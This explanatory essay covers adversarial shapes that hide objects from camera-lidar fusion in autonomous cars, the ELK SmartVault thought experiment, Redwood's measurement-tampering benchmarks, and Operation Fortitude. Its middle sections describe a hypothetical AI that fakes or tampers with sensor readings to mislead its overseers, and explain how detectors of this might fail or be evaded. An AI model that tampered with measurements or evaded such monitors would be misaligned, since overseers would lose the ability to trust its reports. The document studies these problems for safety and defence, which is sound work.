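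Mitra and Pauly found that the desired shadows often contradicted each other, so their program looks for a sculpture whose shadows come as close as possible to the pictures. An artist can then remove material with editing tools that preserve the shadows. Small changes to the pictures may not matter to an artist, but someone imitating a particular object has to match its outlines. Camouflage has to reproduce a picture of the empty scene, which an object that fills part of the scene usually can't do from every direction.

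### One shape against a camera and a laser

Many self-driving cars use a laser scanner, or lidar, as well as cameras. The scanner sends out pulses of light and times their return to locate many points on nearby surfaces. Ivy painted on a box would barely change the positions of those points, so the scanner would still record something box-shaped in the road. False laser pulses can add points to the scanner's data, but nobody had shown that they would also mislead the program that interprets the camera pictures.

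Engineers therefore expected that *fusion*, combining the data from both sensors, would protect a car against tricks aimed at either one. As long as one sensor's data was still correct, a suitable program could rely on it. An attacker could target both sensors, using paint for the camera and false pulses for the scanner, but would have to coordinate the two.

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, questioned the assumption that at least one sensor would remain reliable. An object's shape affects both the laser points and the camera picture, so a single change to the shape might mislead the programs that interpret them. They used a computer search to alter the shapes of a traffic cone, a bench and a child's toy car by a few centimetres, while keeping them recognisable to people.

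The researchers tested the shapes on two laser programs and two camera programs, which made four possible pairs, from the open-source driving systems Baidu Apollo and Autoware.AI. For each type of object, they chose 100 recorded road scenes in which the ordinary version was always detected, and drew the altered version into the camera picture and laser data. In most tests the object was seven metres ahead, roughly the braking distance at 25 miles per hour.

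An altered object counted as a success only when both programs missed it. This test is strict because no rule for combining the programs' outputs can recover an object that neither detected. Both programs missed the cones and benches in all 100 scenes, and the toy cars in 91 to 97, depending on the pair of programs.

Cao and colleagues then tested printed objects with real sensors, and finally a complete driving system in a simulator.

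| Test | Ordinary object | Altered object |
|---|---|---|
| Full-size cube on a road, laser only | detected in 84 of 99 frames | detected in 1 of 108 frames |
| Miniature cone, camera and laser | detected at 19 of 20 positions | detected at 2 of 20 positions |
| Full-size cone in a driving simulator | car stopped in all 100 runs | car hit the cone in all 100 runs |

The sensors worked properly in these tests. The scanner recorded points on the cone's surface, and the camera picture showed a slightly battered cone. In a survey of 105 people, participants found the altered cone about as innocent-looking as an ordinary one. The errors occurred in the two programs, so this was staging rather than tampering, although the stager had studied the software as well as the scene.

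When the researchers dented cones at random by a similar amount, both programs missed only 8% of them. A cruder search, which tried 2,000 shapes for each scene, raised the miss rate to 9%, and the main method raised it to 100%. Tests on battered cones from real roadworks would therefore have been little guide to how the programs handle a shape that someone had selected because both missed it.

### Limits of the cone experiment

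The only physical test with both sensors used a cone at less than a sixth of full size, on a printed road in a laboratory. The 20 positions all lay within a six-centimetre square, which the researchers chose because the programs detected the ordinary cone best there. If the positions were a random sample of similar ones, 18 successes in 20 would be compatible with a true success rate of about 70% to 97%. The road test used a real vehicle and a full-size object but did not test the camera. By the time the researchers wanted to include it, they no longer had access to the vehicle.

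The 100 simulated crashes show only that the result was repeatable in one setting, because the runs all used the same cone and road, with small differences in timing and path. Cars may also have a separate emergency brake that relies on radar or ultrasound, but Cao and colleagues point out that these systems often fail to prevent crashes.

The method also assumed complete knowledge of the programs. When the researchers tested toy cars designed for one pair of programs on the other pairs, about 75% still escaped detection. However, the four pairs combined only two laser programs with two camera programs, so many pairs shared a program. A manufacturer's software might be harder to deceive if it were secret and quite different from these programs.

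Finally, both sensors were on the same car and faced the cone from nearly the same direction. In a separate test on recorded scenes, the altered cone escaped detection more than 95% of the time at distances from 5 to 35 metres. But the researchers moved it sideways by no more than ten centimetres, which changes the viewing direction by only about one degree at five metres. The painted boxes had to remain hidden across a much wider range of directions.

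The programs in these tests had to recognise objects they had learned about. A simpler program that used the same laser data to check only whether something solid stood in the lane might have stopped the car, although it would probably also brake for harmless things such as a plastic bag. Cao and colleagues did not test such a program.

### Defences and newer tests

Of the several defences Cao and colleagues tried, smoothing the sensor data worked best. It reduced the attack's success rate for the cone from 100% to 66% without making the programs miss ordinary cones. Retraining one camera program on altered benches reduced the rate for benches to 69%. The defences may work less well against objects redesigned to overcome them, which the researchers did not test.

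They also suggested adding radar, or more cameras and scanners at different positions, but warned that an object's shape affects radar too. *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2024) reported an attack on a camera, a laser scanner and radar together. In testing on a real vehicle, two small objects continuously hid another vehicle from the combined system. The researchers describe the objects as cheap and easy to make, so adding a third type of sensor did not prevent this deception or, apparently, make it very expensive.

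An attacker may not need to deceive every sensor. According to the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), Hallyburton and co-workers misled all eight perception programs they tested in 2022, including some that also used a camera, by sending false signals to the laser scanner alone. False laser points in the same direction as a real car can match the camera image while putting the car at the wrong distance. A camera judges distance poorly, so it provides little check on this error.

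The systems that Cao and colleagues attacked interpreted each sensor's data separately and then combined the results using fixed rules. Many newer systems use a single neural network to combine the data earlier. *AdvMTO* (2026) tested deceptive objects against networks of this kind. Against one of them, BEVFusion, changing only the object's appearance succeeded in 22.89% of cases, while changing its shape as well succeeded in 80.72%. The laser data therefore gave some protection against changes in appearance, but much less against an object designed to deceive both sensors. Another network, DeepInteraction, was more vulnerable, and attacks on it succeeded in 100% of cases in one comparison.

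Combining sensors helps less if the program relies too heavily on one of them. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that the systems it tested were very sensitive to attacks on the camera and less affected by the radar attacks it tried. It recommends checking whether the camera and radar agree, and estimating how reliable each is at a given moment, but it did not build or test such a defence.

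*AD²* (2026) describes a program that looks for inconsistencies between cameras with overlapping views and between successive pictures from the same camera. It should work best against altered pictures, because the changes may not match across cameras or over time. But a cone standing in the road appears in the correct place in every picture and moves correctly as the car approaches, so the program would need another way to detect it.

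Using different detection programs might make a designer's work harder even if the sensors stay the same. In laser-only simulations, *OBJVanish* (2025) found that changing the attributes of a single object did not deceive different programs consistently, but combinations of several objects worked against most of them. These results seem worse for the designer than the 75% transfer rate for the toy cars, though the objects and programs were different. They suggest that a car could benefit from two programs that interpret the same data in unrelated ways, at least until someone designs a scene to deceive both.

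Most of this evidence still comes from recordings and simulations. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies, published from 2019 to 2025, of attacks on self-driving cars' perception. Only seven attacked systems that combined sensors, and fewer than half of the 48 included physical tests. Some of the other studies recommended combining sensors as a defence against the attack they had found, but they usually did not test whether it worked. Khan and colleagues call for experiments on test tracks or with real sensor hardware, which would also show how weather and changing light affect the objects.

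### What each addition costs the designer

If an added camera shows a side of the box that no other camera does, the designer only has to paint that side. But if it shows a side already painted for another camera, the designer may have to let the box be visible in one view to keep it hidden in the other. An exact match can become impossible with only two cameras, as it did with the ivy and the brick.

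Because people's eyesight is imperfect, camouflage can deceive them without being perfect. GANmouflage could not match every background exactly, yet people missed more than half its cubes. A computer that compared several pictures at once would probably be harder to deceive, since it could use the pattern to work out the cube's distance. The two camouflage studies didn't test this, so they show how difficult it is to deceive one person at an unknown position, but not how difficult it is to deceive several cameras working together.

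When a laser scanner is added, the designer has to change the object's shape because paint alone is no longer enough. This restricts the designer more than another camera of the same kind might, because the scanner measures distance directly. But in the experiments with self-driving cars, the object could still appear in the data as long as the programs misinterpreted it. There may be many shapes that two programs both misinterpret, even though no visible cone can look exactly like an empty road. Adding radar restricts the shape further, but Zhu and colleagues still found objects that worked.

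None of these experiments found a number of sensors beyond which deceiving the programs became impossible, because each tested a fixed set of sensors and most reported only whether the search succeeded. A better test would add cameras from new directions, then a scanner, then radar, while keeping the designer's computing time and printing budget the same. If the success rate fell sharply at one step, the researchers could repeat that step with more computing time and a larger printing budget to see whether the designer had lacked resources or whether no shape could deceive all the sensors.

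An observer may be protected well enough if a convincing fake costs its maker more than it is worth. Makers of military decoys face this added cost when they give heat or radar signatures to decoys that already look right in a photograph. The altered cone was cheap to copy once its shape had been found, so a car maker would have to make the search itself expensive, for example by changing the programs often enough that old designs stopped working.

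## The guarded diamond: a thought experiment and its test

The researchers who reshaped the traffic cone searched for a shape that would fool a car by testing each one on copies of the car's detection programs. An AI system that can predict what a set of cameras will record could search for misleading actions in much the same way. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explore this possibility through a thought experiment about a diamond in a vault. They wrote the paper at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to make powerful AI systems safe.

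The building, called the SmartVault, has so many sensors, motors and other devices that its owner can't operate it, so an AI does. Part of the AI, the *predictor*, takes the camera's recording so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, another program learns to imitate their ratings, and the AI carries out the actions whose predicted video scores highest.

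Most of the action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people judge only the video. Stopping a robber produces a video of a diamond on its pedestal. Letting the robber take the diamond and staging the scene with a fake produces the same video, as does tampering with the camera's signal. If the videos look equally good, nothing in the search favours the plan that keeps the diamond.

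### Would more sensors protect the diamond?

The owner could install cameras that watch each other, add other kinds of sensor, or ask people to look more carefully. Christiano and colleagues think having many independent sensors is sensible but don't want to rely on them. Such precautions might fail against an AI that makes sophisticated enough plans, and even if they worked against one AI, they might not work against the next. The researchers also think it is dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI while that AI searches for ways around them.

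This is a reason to prepare for the worst case, but it doesn't prove that every fixed set of sensors fails. That conclusion needs three premises, each of which can be false.

One premise is that the AI can predict every sensor. A single overlooked sensor can expose tampering, so the owner could hide one after the AI has finished learning. However, the AI might notice it or work out its likely location from the owner's habits, and a hidden camera would not reveal that the diamond had been swapped for a good replica.

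The AI must also have the means to produce a false result that passes every sensor's check. Cubic zirconia looks like diamond, but a stone of the same size weighs over half as much again, so a scale would expose it. A laboratory-grown diamond would pass the scale and most simple tests, but it costs more than cubic zirconia. As the owner adds tests, the cheapest stone that passes them all becomes more like a real diamond of the same quality. Eventually, an owner who only wanted such a diamond would have no reason to mind the swap. Extra tests may not make tampering harder in the same way. If ten sensors report to one computer, an AI that controls the computer can falsify ten readings almost as easily as one.

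Finally, for the deception to work, nobody can add a check that the AI did not foresee. After the AI has acted, the owner might decide to take the stone to a jeweller. An AI that understood people well might expect this, and any new test still depends on an instrument and a record that the AI hasn't altered. But preparing for every test anyone might think of is much harder than preparing for a known list.

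Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the problem may never arise. They study the worst case because a safeguard that depends on people outwitting the AI could stop working soon after AI systems surpass people, perhaps with little warning.

### Asking the predictor

Their preferred approach is to get the missing information from the predictor. If someone tampers with the signal so that the camera shows a diamond, and the predictor correctly predicts this, its calculations must take the tampering into account in some form. They therefore contain information that the video doesn't show. The problem of getting a model to report such information is called eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

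The owner could train a *reporter*, an extra part of the model that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can supply reliable training answers only for cases they understand, and at least two kinds of reporter would match those answers. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's representation of events into human terms, while a *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

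| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The AI stops the robber in plain view | diamond present | diamond present |
| The robber visibly takes the diamond | diamond gone | diamond gone |
| The AI swaps the diamond for a perfect fake | diamond gone | diamond present |

The training examples come from cases like those in the top two rows, so they can't show which reporter the owner has. If the people who label the examples make mistakes, training even favours the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

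Harder training examples help only up to a point. Suppose a person operates the vault, exploits one of 100 software flaws that people could discover, and labels the result correctly. An observer who thinks of only three other flaws will miss the trick, so a reporter that imitates this observer will fail in training. But a reporter that imitates a more thorough person, who checks for all 100 flaws, will pass and still miss an attack based on physics that no person understands.

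Christiano and colleagues also consider whether AI assistants could teach people more physics. They worry that training a predictor may be a more efficient way to acquire some knowledge than any process that also explains it to people. In the worst case, the predictor might not use any concept that corresponds to "diamond", and people who examined its calculations would not know how to label them.

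Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reject a training method as soon as they can describe one plausible case in which it fails. This standard is strict, so a rejected method might still work on real systems. ARC later offered prizes for new proposals, and its *ELK prize results* (2022) describes a way several of them could fail. The reporter might use the predictor's internal state only as a random number to choose among stories that fit the video.

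### Three sensors and one diamond

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, another AI safety group, ran experiments on a narrower version of the problem in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). In *measurement tampering*, an AI makes several measurements look good at once without achieving the result they are supposed to measure. The researchers hoped that having several measurements would make the deception easier to detect from the predictor's internals.

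Suppose the vault has a camera, a scale under the pedestal and a light meter that measures the diamond's sparkle. When the diamond is there, it causes all three readings. An AI that has let a robber take it might replay old video and falsify the signals from the scale and the light meter. The readings would still agree, but because of the tampering rather than the diamond.

Tampering that partly fails can leave evidence. If each of the three tricks works 80% of the time, independently, all three work in 51% of attempts, and 48% produce a mixture of good and bad readings. In a vault where honest actions rarely produce mixed readings, the owner can treat these cases as examples of tampering without knowing what happened to the diamond. But if each trick works 99% of the time, only about 3% of attempts give mixed readings, so a skilled tamperer leaves few examples to learn from. Roger and colleagues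 suggest that people could produce examples of partial tampering themselves, or train a model to tamper somewhere safe.

The predictor may also arrive at its predictions differently in the two cases. When the diamond is present, the predictor may work out that it is there once and use the result to predict all three readings. When someone has tampered with the sensors, the predictor has to work out what the tampering does to them. Roger and colleagues imagine a helper who understands only the predictor's calculations in ordinary cases. If the helper sees how the predictor reached the camera reading for a real diamond, they will recognise the usual step and expect the scale and the light meter to give good readings too. The calculation for a replayed video will look unfamiliar, and the helper won't know what the scale will read.

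The researchers call this idea speculative. A predictor might calculate each reading separately even when the diamond is there, or represent the diamond differently in unfamiliar situations.

### Four sets of examples

To test the idea, Roger and colleagues built four datasets. In each, the *trusted* examples are simple cases where all measurements match the truth. The *untrusted* examples include *real positives*, where every measurement is good because the outcome is good, and *fake positives*, where every measurement is good even though the outcome is bad. The detection methods could use the measurements but not the true outcomes, which the researchers kept for scoring.

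| Dataset | Measurements | Trusted examples |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | shine, hardness and printed contents | programs built from simple actions |
| Generated stories | bank website, phone call and transactions | stories in very simple English |
| Text properties | joy, predictions and a film reference | texts revised under a separate group of conditions |
| Function correctness | five to ten software tests | functions of four lines or fewer |

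The vault examples are short computer programs. Each starts with a list that contains an object called Diamond. A "protector" and a "robber" then run commands that may change the list, and the program prints the greatest shine and hardness of any object in the list and a description of its contents. In one fake positive, the protector replaces the commands that report shine and contents, and the robber then swaps the diamond for a rock of equal hardness. Each of eight versions of the dataset had 5,000 trusted and 20,000 untrusted training examples. The untrusted examples were 8,000 real positives, 2,000 fake positives, 7,000 with only bad readings and 3,000 with mixed readings.

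OpenAI's language model GPT-4 wrote the stories, in which an AI has to earn a certain profit by a deadline and describes its plan. GPT-4 then predicted what an auditor would find by looking at the bank's website, phoning the bank and checking the transactions. In one fake positive, the AI forges the website and prepares voices for invented customers. In some other stories, hackers try to make it look as if the AI missed its target. GPT-4 also labeled whether the AI had really earned the money, so misreading a story could distort both the measurements and the label.

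In the text dataset, a language model revises a passage according to a list of conditions. If the last condition holds, the model adds joy, predictions and a reference to a film. The measurements check for these additions, but other conditions can lead to similar additions. The task is to tell whether the last condition held. Roger and colleagues describe this dataset as very artificial.

The function dataset is closer to ordinary programming. In one example, a function that should add two numbers instead doubles the first. It passes the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4 but would give 2 for 1 + 2. Both tests miss the error because each adds a number to itself, even though nobody has altered a measurement.

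### The detection methods

The researchers first trained language models to predict the measurements. One of the two simplest detectors was a model trained only on trusted examples, which might learn to recognise good outcomes. The other was the measurement predictor itself, which might be less confident about fake positives.

Several other methods use a *linear probe*, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers inside a model. *Probing for evidence of tampering* trains the probe to distinguish trusted examples from untrusted ones with mixed readings. The researchers then apply it to examples in which every reading is good, hoping that complete tampering looks like partial tampering inside the model. *Dirtiness probing* compares trusted positives with all untrusted positives, assuming that the fake ones look stranger than the real ones.

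*Probing after concept erasure*, or PACE, first strips the model's internal numbers of the simple signal for whether every measurement is good. It then trains a probe on the trusted examples. Without that signal, the probe may have to rely on the true outcome. *Exclusion fine-tuning* continues training the whole model to predict individual measurements in every example, but leaves out untrusted positives when training it to predict whether all the measurements are good. The researchers hoped that this combined prediction would depend on the diamond rather than the tricks.

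### The scores from 2023

They scored each method by its AUROC, which here measures how reliably it ranked real positives above fake ones. On the vault programs, probing for evidence of tampering reached 0.93, dirtiness probing 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. These three methods and PACE all beat the simple detectors. The paper describes the gap between them and a probe trained on the true outcomes as small in one place and substantial in another.

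A detector also needs a cutoff score, below which it rejects an example. The researchers tried to choose one that would let through 5% of fake positives, using only the pattern of scores. Their cutoffs actually let through 3.8% with the evidence probe and 3.5% with the dirtiness probe. If the scores of real and fake positives followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.93 that let through 5% of the fakes would also reject about a third of the real positives. On the 8,000 real and 2,000 fake positives in the vault data, it would raise the share of real ones among those accepted from 80% to about 98%.

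Results were weaker on the other datasets. On the stories, probing for evidence of tampering did best but was far from perfect, and some of the simpler methods tended to score fake positives above real ones. On the text dataset, probing for tampering beat the simple detectors but did much worse than a probe trained on the truth. On the functions, where the models also struggled to predict the measurements, no method clearly improved on the simple detectors. The models had between 350 million and 7 billion parameters, so these scores are weak evidence of how the methods would work on much larger current systems.

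Even the good vault scores may not have come from the intended mechanism. Roger and colleagues got 0.90 from a simpler procedure that used only part of exclusion fine-tuning, so their explanation of why the full method works probably doesn't account for its score. Replacing the programs' keywords and symbols with random letters also hardly changed the results. They took this as a hint that the models relied mainly on patterns in the data and little on what they had learned about code.

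The evidence probe stopped working when the researchers added a passage to the stories stating whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering. It had apparently learned to detect whether the auditor would find evidence, rather than whether tampering had occurred. This is a more serious weakness, because a competent tamperer makes sure that the auditor finds none.

### A replica instead of three tricks

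The vault programs combine tampering, such as replacing the command that reports shine, with staging, such as leaving an equally hard rock in the vault. The published scores don't separate the two, so they don't measure how well the methods detect staging alone.

Suppose the AI replaces the diamond with one replica that has the right appearance, weight and sparkle. All three readings again have a single cause, the stone on the pedestal. The predictor can derive them through the same steps as before, and the imagined helper would see nothing unusual.

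The predictor may not even represent the difference, in which case a probe can't recover it. Training rewards correct predictions of the readings, which are the same for both stones. To predict them after a swap, the predictor only needs to represent that a stone with the right properties ends up on the pedestal. It might also track where the diamond went, but training doesn't reward this if it never affects a reading.

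Staging that leaves small traces is a more promising case. *Some hacky ELK ideas*, a blog post on the same thought experiment, considers a screen placed in front of a working camera, so that the camera films a picture of the vault. If the screen flickers slightly, a good predictor has to include the flicker in its predicted video, and representing the screen helps it do so. The difficulty, according to the post, is that people don't know which signs of the screen the predictor has learned to look for.

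Failed attempts can also reveal staging. Many replicas will look right but weigh too much, and these mixed readings could help train a probe to detect the model's internal representation of a swap, if it has one. This works best when honest behaviour seldom gives mixed readings. In robot training, an arm that blocks one camera during a real grasp can produce the same disagreement as a hovering gripper. Roger and colleagues had similar trouble with the text and function datasets, where mixed readings often had innocent causes.

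The Alignment Research Center's later approach, described in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), is meant to distinguish cases where the diamond stays in the vault from cases where someone tampers with the cameras or swaps the diamond for a fake. If the fake were a perfect replica, this would require a predictor that represents more than its sensors can detect.

### Objections and replies

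A reviewer commenting under *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, the researchers' own account of the work, questions whether measurement tampering is a distinct problem and doubts that anyone can build robust, redundant measurements for most of the important tasks people will give to advanced AI. The researchers had already restricted their claim to concrete, short-term results, such as those of a power plant run by an AI, where meters can show whether it generates electricity or buys and resells it. They contrast this with research whose value people can recognise only once it is finished. The two sides disagree mainly about how many important tasks resemble the power plant.

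In the discussion of *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), a later post by the same team, critics raise another objection. They argue that training an AI against the detector would push it towards actions that have most of the benefits of tampering but fall outside the detector's definition. The AI would also have an incentive not to develop a clear internal distinction between tampering and acceptable behaviour.

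The reply proposes giving human raters a report on the AI's thousands of actions and their effects, so that the detector need only catch interference with the report or the raters. The hope is that such interference differs so clearly from other behaviour inside the AI that a fixed detector will be enough. But the drawer experiments showed how quickly a robot's policy can shift towards the errors of a fixed judge. The 2023 datasets did not test detectors under such pressure, because the researchers wrote the tampering into the examples themselves and no AI was trying to evade the detector. They also admit that they have no precise definition that would show whether a dataset has the structure their methods need.

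### Work in 2025 and 2026

*ACE and Diverse Generalization* (2025) starts from the fact that "the diamond is there" and "all the measurements are good" fit the trusted examples equally well. It trains several classifiers together, encouraging them to disagree confidently on some of the other examples so that each may learn a different rule. The paper reports strong performance on the measurement tampering task. Someone still has to identify which classifier has learned about the diamond, and even that classifier might be wrong if a perfect replica replaced the diamond.

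Other recent experiments test whether models have information that they leave out of their answers. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) altered the output of 19 language models while they were writing it. Every model then assigned lower probabilities to the words that followed, which suggests that the change registered internally. Yet the models almost never reported tampering, and when they mentioned the odd word, they attributed it to an innocent cause such as a typing error or a joke. This supports examining a model's internal state as well as asking it questions, although the researchers altered text rather than sensor readings.

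*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) used six methods to read from a language model's internals whether a name referred to something real or invented. It cautions that such readings show where the model encodes the distinction, but not whether the distinction affects what the model does. A vault owner who only wanted an alarm could still use such a reading, but one who wanted to stop the AI from tampering would need to know whether changing the signal changed the AI's plans.

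In 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped that by the end of 2022 they would either make significant progress on ELK or understand clearly why it was hard. In a 2026 post on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic still listed ELK among the alignment tasks that are hard to supervise, unlike those whose success researchers can measure with public benchmarks.

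## Operation Fortitude: a false army reported by many channels

In the SmartVault thought experiment, the AI has to predict what every sensor will record before it can fake a result. Allied planners faced a similar task in 1944, when German intelligence was watching England through spies, intercepted radio traffic and aerial photographs. The Allies were preparing to land in Normandy, but the planners wanted German commanders to expect the main landing some 150 miles away at the Pas de Calais, where the Channel is narrowest, and to keep troops there even after the fighting in Normandy began.

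They called this plan Fortitude South, and a companion plan, Fortitude North, threatened Norway. Fortitude South depended on the First United States Army Group (FUSAG), a force supposedly waiting in south-east England under General George Patton. *A Bodyguard of Lies* (2019) describes FUSAG as existing only on paper, although the planners assigned some real units to it. In their story, FUSAG would cross to Calais in mid-July, 45 days after the first landing on D-Day. The Germans could then treat Normandy as a feint, so the real invasion would not immediately disprove the story.

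A deception can change what an enemy believes without changing what the enemy does. Daniel, Herbig and colleagues (1980), in *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception*, argue that planners should judge success by whether they gain from the enemy's actions. Fortitude did well by that measure, because powerful German forces stayed near Calais for six weeks after D-Day. But the Germans never became certain. They concentrated their forces at Calais but still covered the coast from Belgium to Cherbourg. Daniel and colleagues place Fortitude about three-quarters of the way along a scale from complete confusion to complete belief in one wrong answer.

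### Agents, radio, dummies and a general

MI5, the British security service, had caught German spies in Britain and made them work as double agents. The Twenty Committee decided what the agents could tell the Abwehr, Germany's military intelligence service. At first the agents sent mostly accurate information, chosen to do limited damage, so that the Abwehr would trust them later.

The British also supplied what looked like independent confirmation. Two agents, code-named Mutt and Jeff, were supposed to be carrying out sabotage, so MI5 helped them blow up some military huts. MI5 planted clues, and local newspapers reported sabotage. The Abwehr could check the agents' claims against the British press, but MI5 had staged the event the press reported.

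The most important agent for Fortitude was Garbo, a Spaniard named Juan Pujol, who claimed to run a large network of informants. He and his British case officer had invented them all. Another agent, Brutus, was a Polish officer who claimed to have a post with FUSAG. The British controlled every report, but the Germans thought they had witnesses in different places with different jobs, whose reports supported each other.

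The Allies staged the radio traffic that the Germans picked up on their own, untampered receivers. Weapons and Warfare's *Dummy landing craft* describes how the radio teams recorded genuine army exercises, learned the technical terms and wrote scripts for servicemen in Kent to read aloud. They avoided making the exchanges too polished, because real operators mishear each other and ask for repeats. For Morse code, they used American operators who had served in Sicily and North Africa, whose personal rhythm German listeners might recognise.

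German listeners could check whether the transmissions came from the right area, whether there were enough of them and whether they sounded like an army's. All these checks would have supported the story, but they could not establish whether there were any troops around the transmitters, which was a job for aerial reconnaissance.

Accounts disagree about how much the dummy equipment contributed. Unseen Histories' *Double Crossing Hitler* describes 250 fake landing craft along the coast from Kent to Great Yarmouth, and a fuel depot near Dover built from fibreboard, scaffolding and old pipes. The Allies occasionally let German aircraft through to photograph them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Fortitude South*, an article from a US Army intelligence journal, calls the dummies an amazing success except for the fake airfields, nearly all of which German pilots discovered and avoided.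 But *Operation Quicksilver (WWII)*, which covers the FUSAG part of the plan, says the deception did not rely mainly on dummies, because German aircraft could no longer fly reconnaissance missions over England.

These accounts may be less far apart than they look. A pilot could photograph landing craft on the coast without flying far inland, whereas dummy tanks in a Kent field needed a deeper and more dangerous flight. The dummies may also have been useful as insurance. If one aircraft had got through and photographed empty harbours, the picture would have contradicted the agents and the radio traffic. Fake landing craft prevented that, even if few Germans ever saw them. A count of the flights that brought back usable photographs would settle much of the disagreement. (For physical decoys in Kosovo in 1999, investigators could at least compare air reports with a search on the ground.)

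Patton was real, so anyone who saw him in Kent could report it truthfully. The Germans thought highly of him and expected the Allies to give him the main attack, so his presence made FUSAG more believable. He made public appearances around south-east England. The magazine Coffee or Die quotes a letter in which he described "working as a decoy for the German divisions" and said he believed his appearances had a considerable effect, though he was not a neutral judge of that. His fame also made the story harder to maintain, because the Allies needed him in France. When he left in July, they gave the imaginary command to another prominent general, Lesley McNair.

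### How much the agents achieved

Historians usually give the double agents most of the credit. Michael Howard, who wrote the official British history of wartime deception, thought the German high command depended almost entirely on them for news from inside Britain. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Field Marshal von Rundstedt, who commanded German forces in the west, cited Garbo's reports. The same article says radio deception also played a major role. Weapons and Warfare cites a German map of 15 May 1944, which the Allies later captured, as evidence of how far the Germans had accepted the false account of Allied forces.

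Coldspur warns in *The Mystery of the Undetected Radios (Part 8)* that even if the Abwehr believed the agents, the high command may not have, or the reports may not have changed German policy. Abwehr officers also had a reason to believe the agents. Coldspur quotes Howard, who thought that officials with comfortable posts in cities such as Lisbon and Madrid felt they were earning their keep as long as they supplied some kind of information. An officer who exposed his best agent as a fraud would have lost the source that justified his job.

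The best-known evidence that the agents influenced a decision comes from 9 June, three days after the landing. Garbo argued in a long report that Normandy was a diversion, and the German high command then stopped armoured reinforcements it had ordered to Normandy. The timing suggests that the report mattered, but commanders who already expected a second landing might have made the same decision without it.

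In the English Heritage article *D-Day's Bodyguard*, Pattison says that Fortitude South saved thousands of Allied lives. That is plausible, but the number depends on how many German divisions would have left Calais without the deception. The Germans would probably have guarded Calais anyway, since it was the shortest crossing and offered a direct route to Germany. Allied bombing had also damaged the railways and bridges that reinforcements needed. Fortitude deserves credit only for the extra delay it caused, which nobody could measure directly.

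### Jones's Lemma

According to the CIA, its Office of Research and Development lacked expertise on deception in the late 1970s and hired outside consultants. One of the resulting studies, *Deception Maxims* (1980), drew ten rules from the experience of wartime planners and named one "Jones's Lemma" after R. V. Jones of British scientific intelligence.

According to the lemma, deception becomes harder as the target has more channels available, but within limits, the target is more likely to believe the deception if the deceiver controls more of those channels.

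Jones illustrated the first part with strips of metal that Allied bombers dropped to confuse German radar. A strip about half as long as the radar's wavelength reflects the signal strongly, so a cloud of strips can look like a formation of aircraft. Jones observed that the strips worked best against defenders who used only radar, and only on one frequency. Strips of one length reflect some other frequencies poorly, and a person listening for engines would hear none. A radar that measured speed could also detect that the strips slow down quickly and drift with the wind.

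Jones's other example was the naval mine. A ship disturbs the earth's magnetic field, makes noise and changes the water pressure beneath its hull. A minesweeper can set off a magnetic mine by towing an electric cable, and an acoustic mine with a noise-maker. A mine that explodes only when it detects all three signals together is much harder to fool because, as Jones pointed out, a decoy that produces every signal is very close to being a ship. Pressure is especially difficult to imitate because the decoy must be roughly the size of a ship and move at a ship's speed.

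The fake diamond became more like a real one as the owner added tests, but FUSAG did not have to become more like a real army as more channels reported it. An agent could report a tank division as easily as a lorry, and a few radio operators could imitate the traffic of thousands of soldiers. The German channels differed in kind, but most carried descriptions or signals that the Allies could produce without the troops. The Allies would have needed something resembling an army only to pass a close look from the air or on the ground.

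A small calculation illustrates the second part of the lemma. Suppose a German analyst thinks Calais is twice as likely as Normandy. Four channels then report troops gathering in Kent, and he considers each report three times as likely if Calais is the target than if Normandy is. If he treats the reports as independent, the odds for Calais rise to 2 × 3⁴, or 162 to 1. If he knew that they shared one source, he should count them as one report, and the odds would be 6 to 1. (The same error can occur whenever intelligence reports trace back to one informant, as some did before the Iraq war.) If he also knew that the source was the Allied deception staff, the reports would give him no reason to favour Calais.

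The phrase "within limits" matters because every controlled channel adds another chance of a mistake. If each of 20 channels independently has a 5% chance of producing a visible contradiction, the chance of at least one is 64%. The planners could reduce this risk by saying less. According to the Federation of American Scientists' article, they released only parts of the story through each channel, and these made sense when the Germans put them together. An agent who reported a shoulder badge or a road convoy could be wrong about its meaning without destroying the story, and a German analyst might trust a conclusion more if he had reached it himself.

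### Reading the enemy's reaction

The planners also knew a good deal about how the Germans were responding. By 1942 the British were decrypting nearly all the Abwehr's radio messages, more than 200 a day. After an agent sent a report, they could sometimes read the version his handler forwarded to Berlin, along with the handler's opinion of it. The Germans also sent the agents questionnaires, which showed what they wanted to know and where they still had doubts.

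Godson and Wirtz (2000), in *Strategic Denial and Deception*, list such feedback among the requirements of a successful deception, along with a coherent plan, an understanding of how the target thinks and channels that reach the target. Feedback lets the deceiver correct the parts of the story that have failed. Suppose a story has ten parts and the target has a 60% chance of believing each one at the first attempt. The chance that the target believes all ten is only 0.6%. If the deceiver learns which parts failed and can retry them once, with the same chance of success, this rises to 17%. A second round of corrections raises it to 52%.

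This assumes that a failed attempt does not arouse suspicion, which favors the deceiver. But it shows how much less useful an extra channel is when the deceiver can also read how its reports were judged. The Germans would have been safer with a channel whose results they kept off the radio, just as robot researchers should keep one camera out of training.

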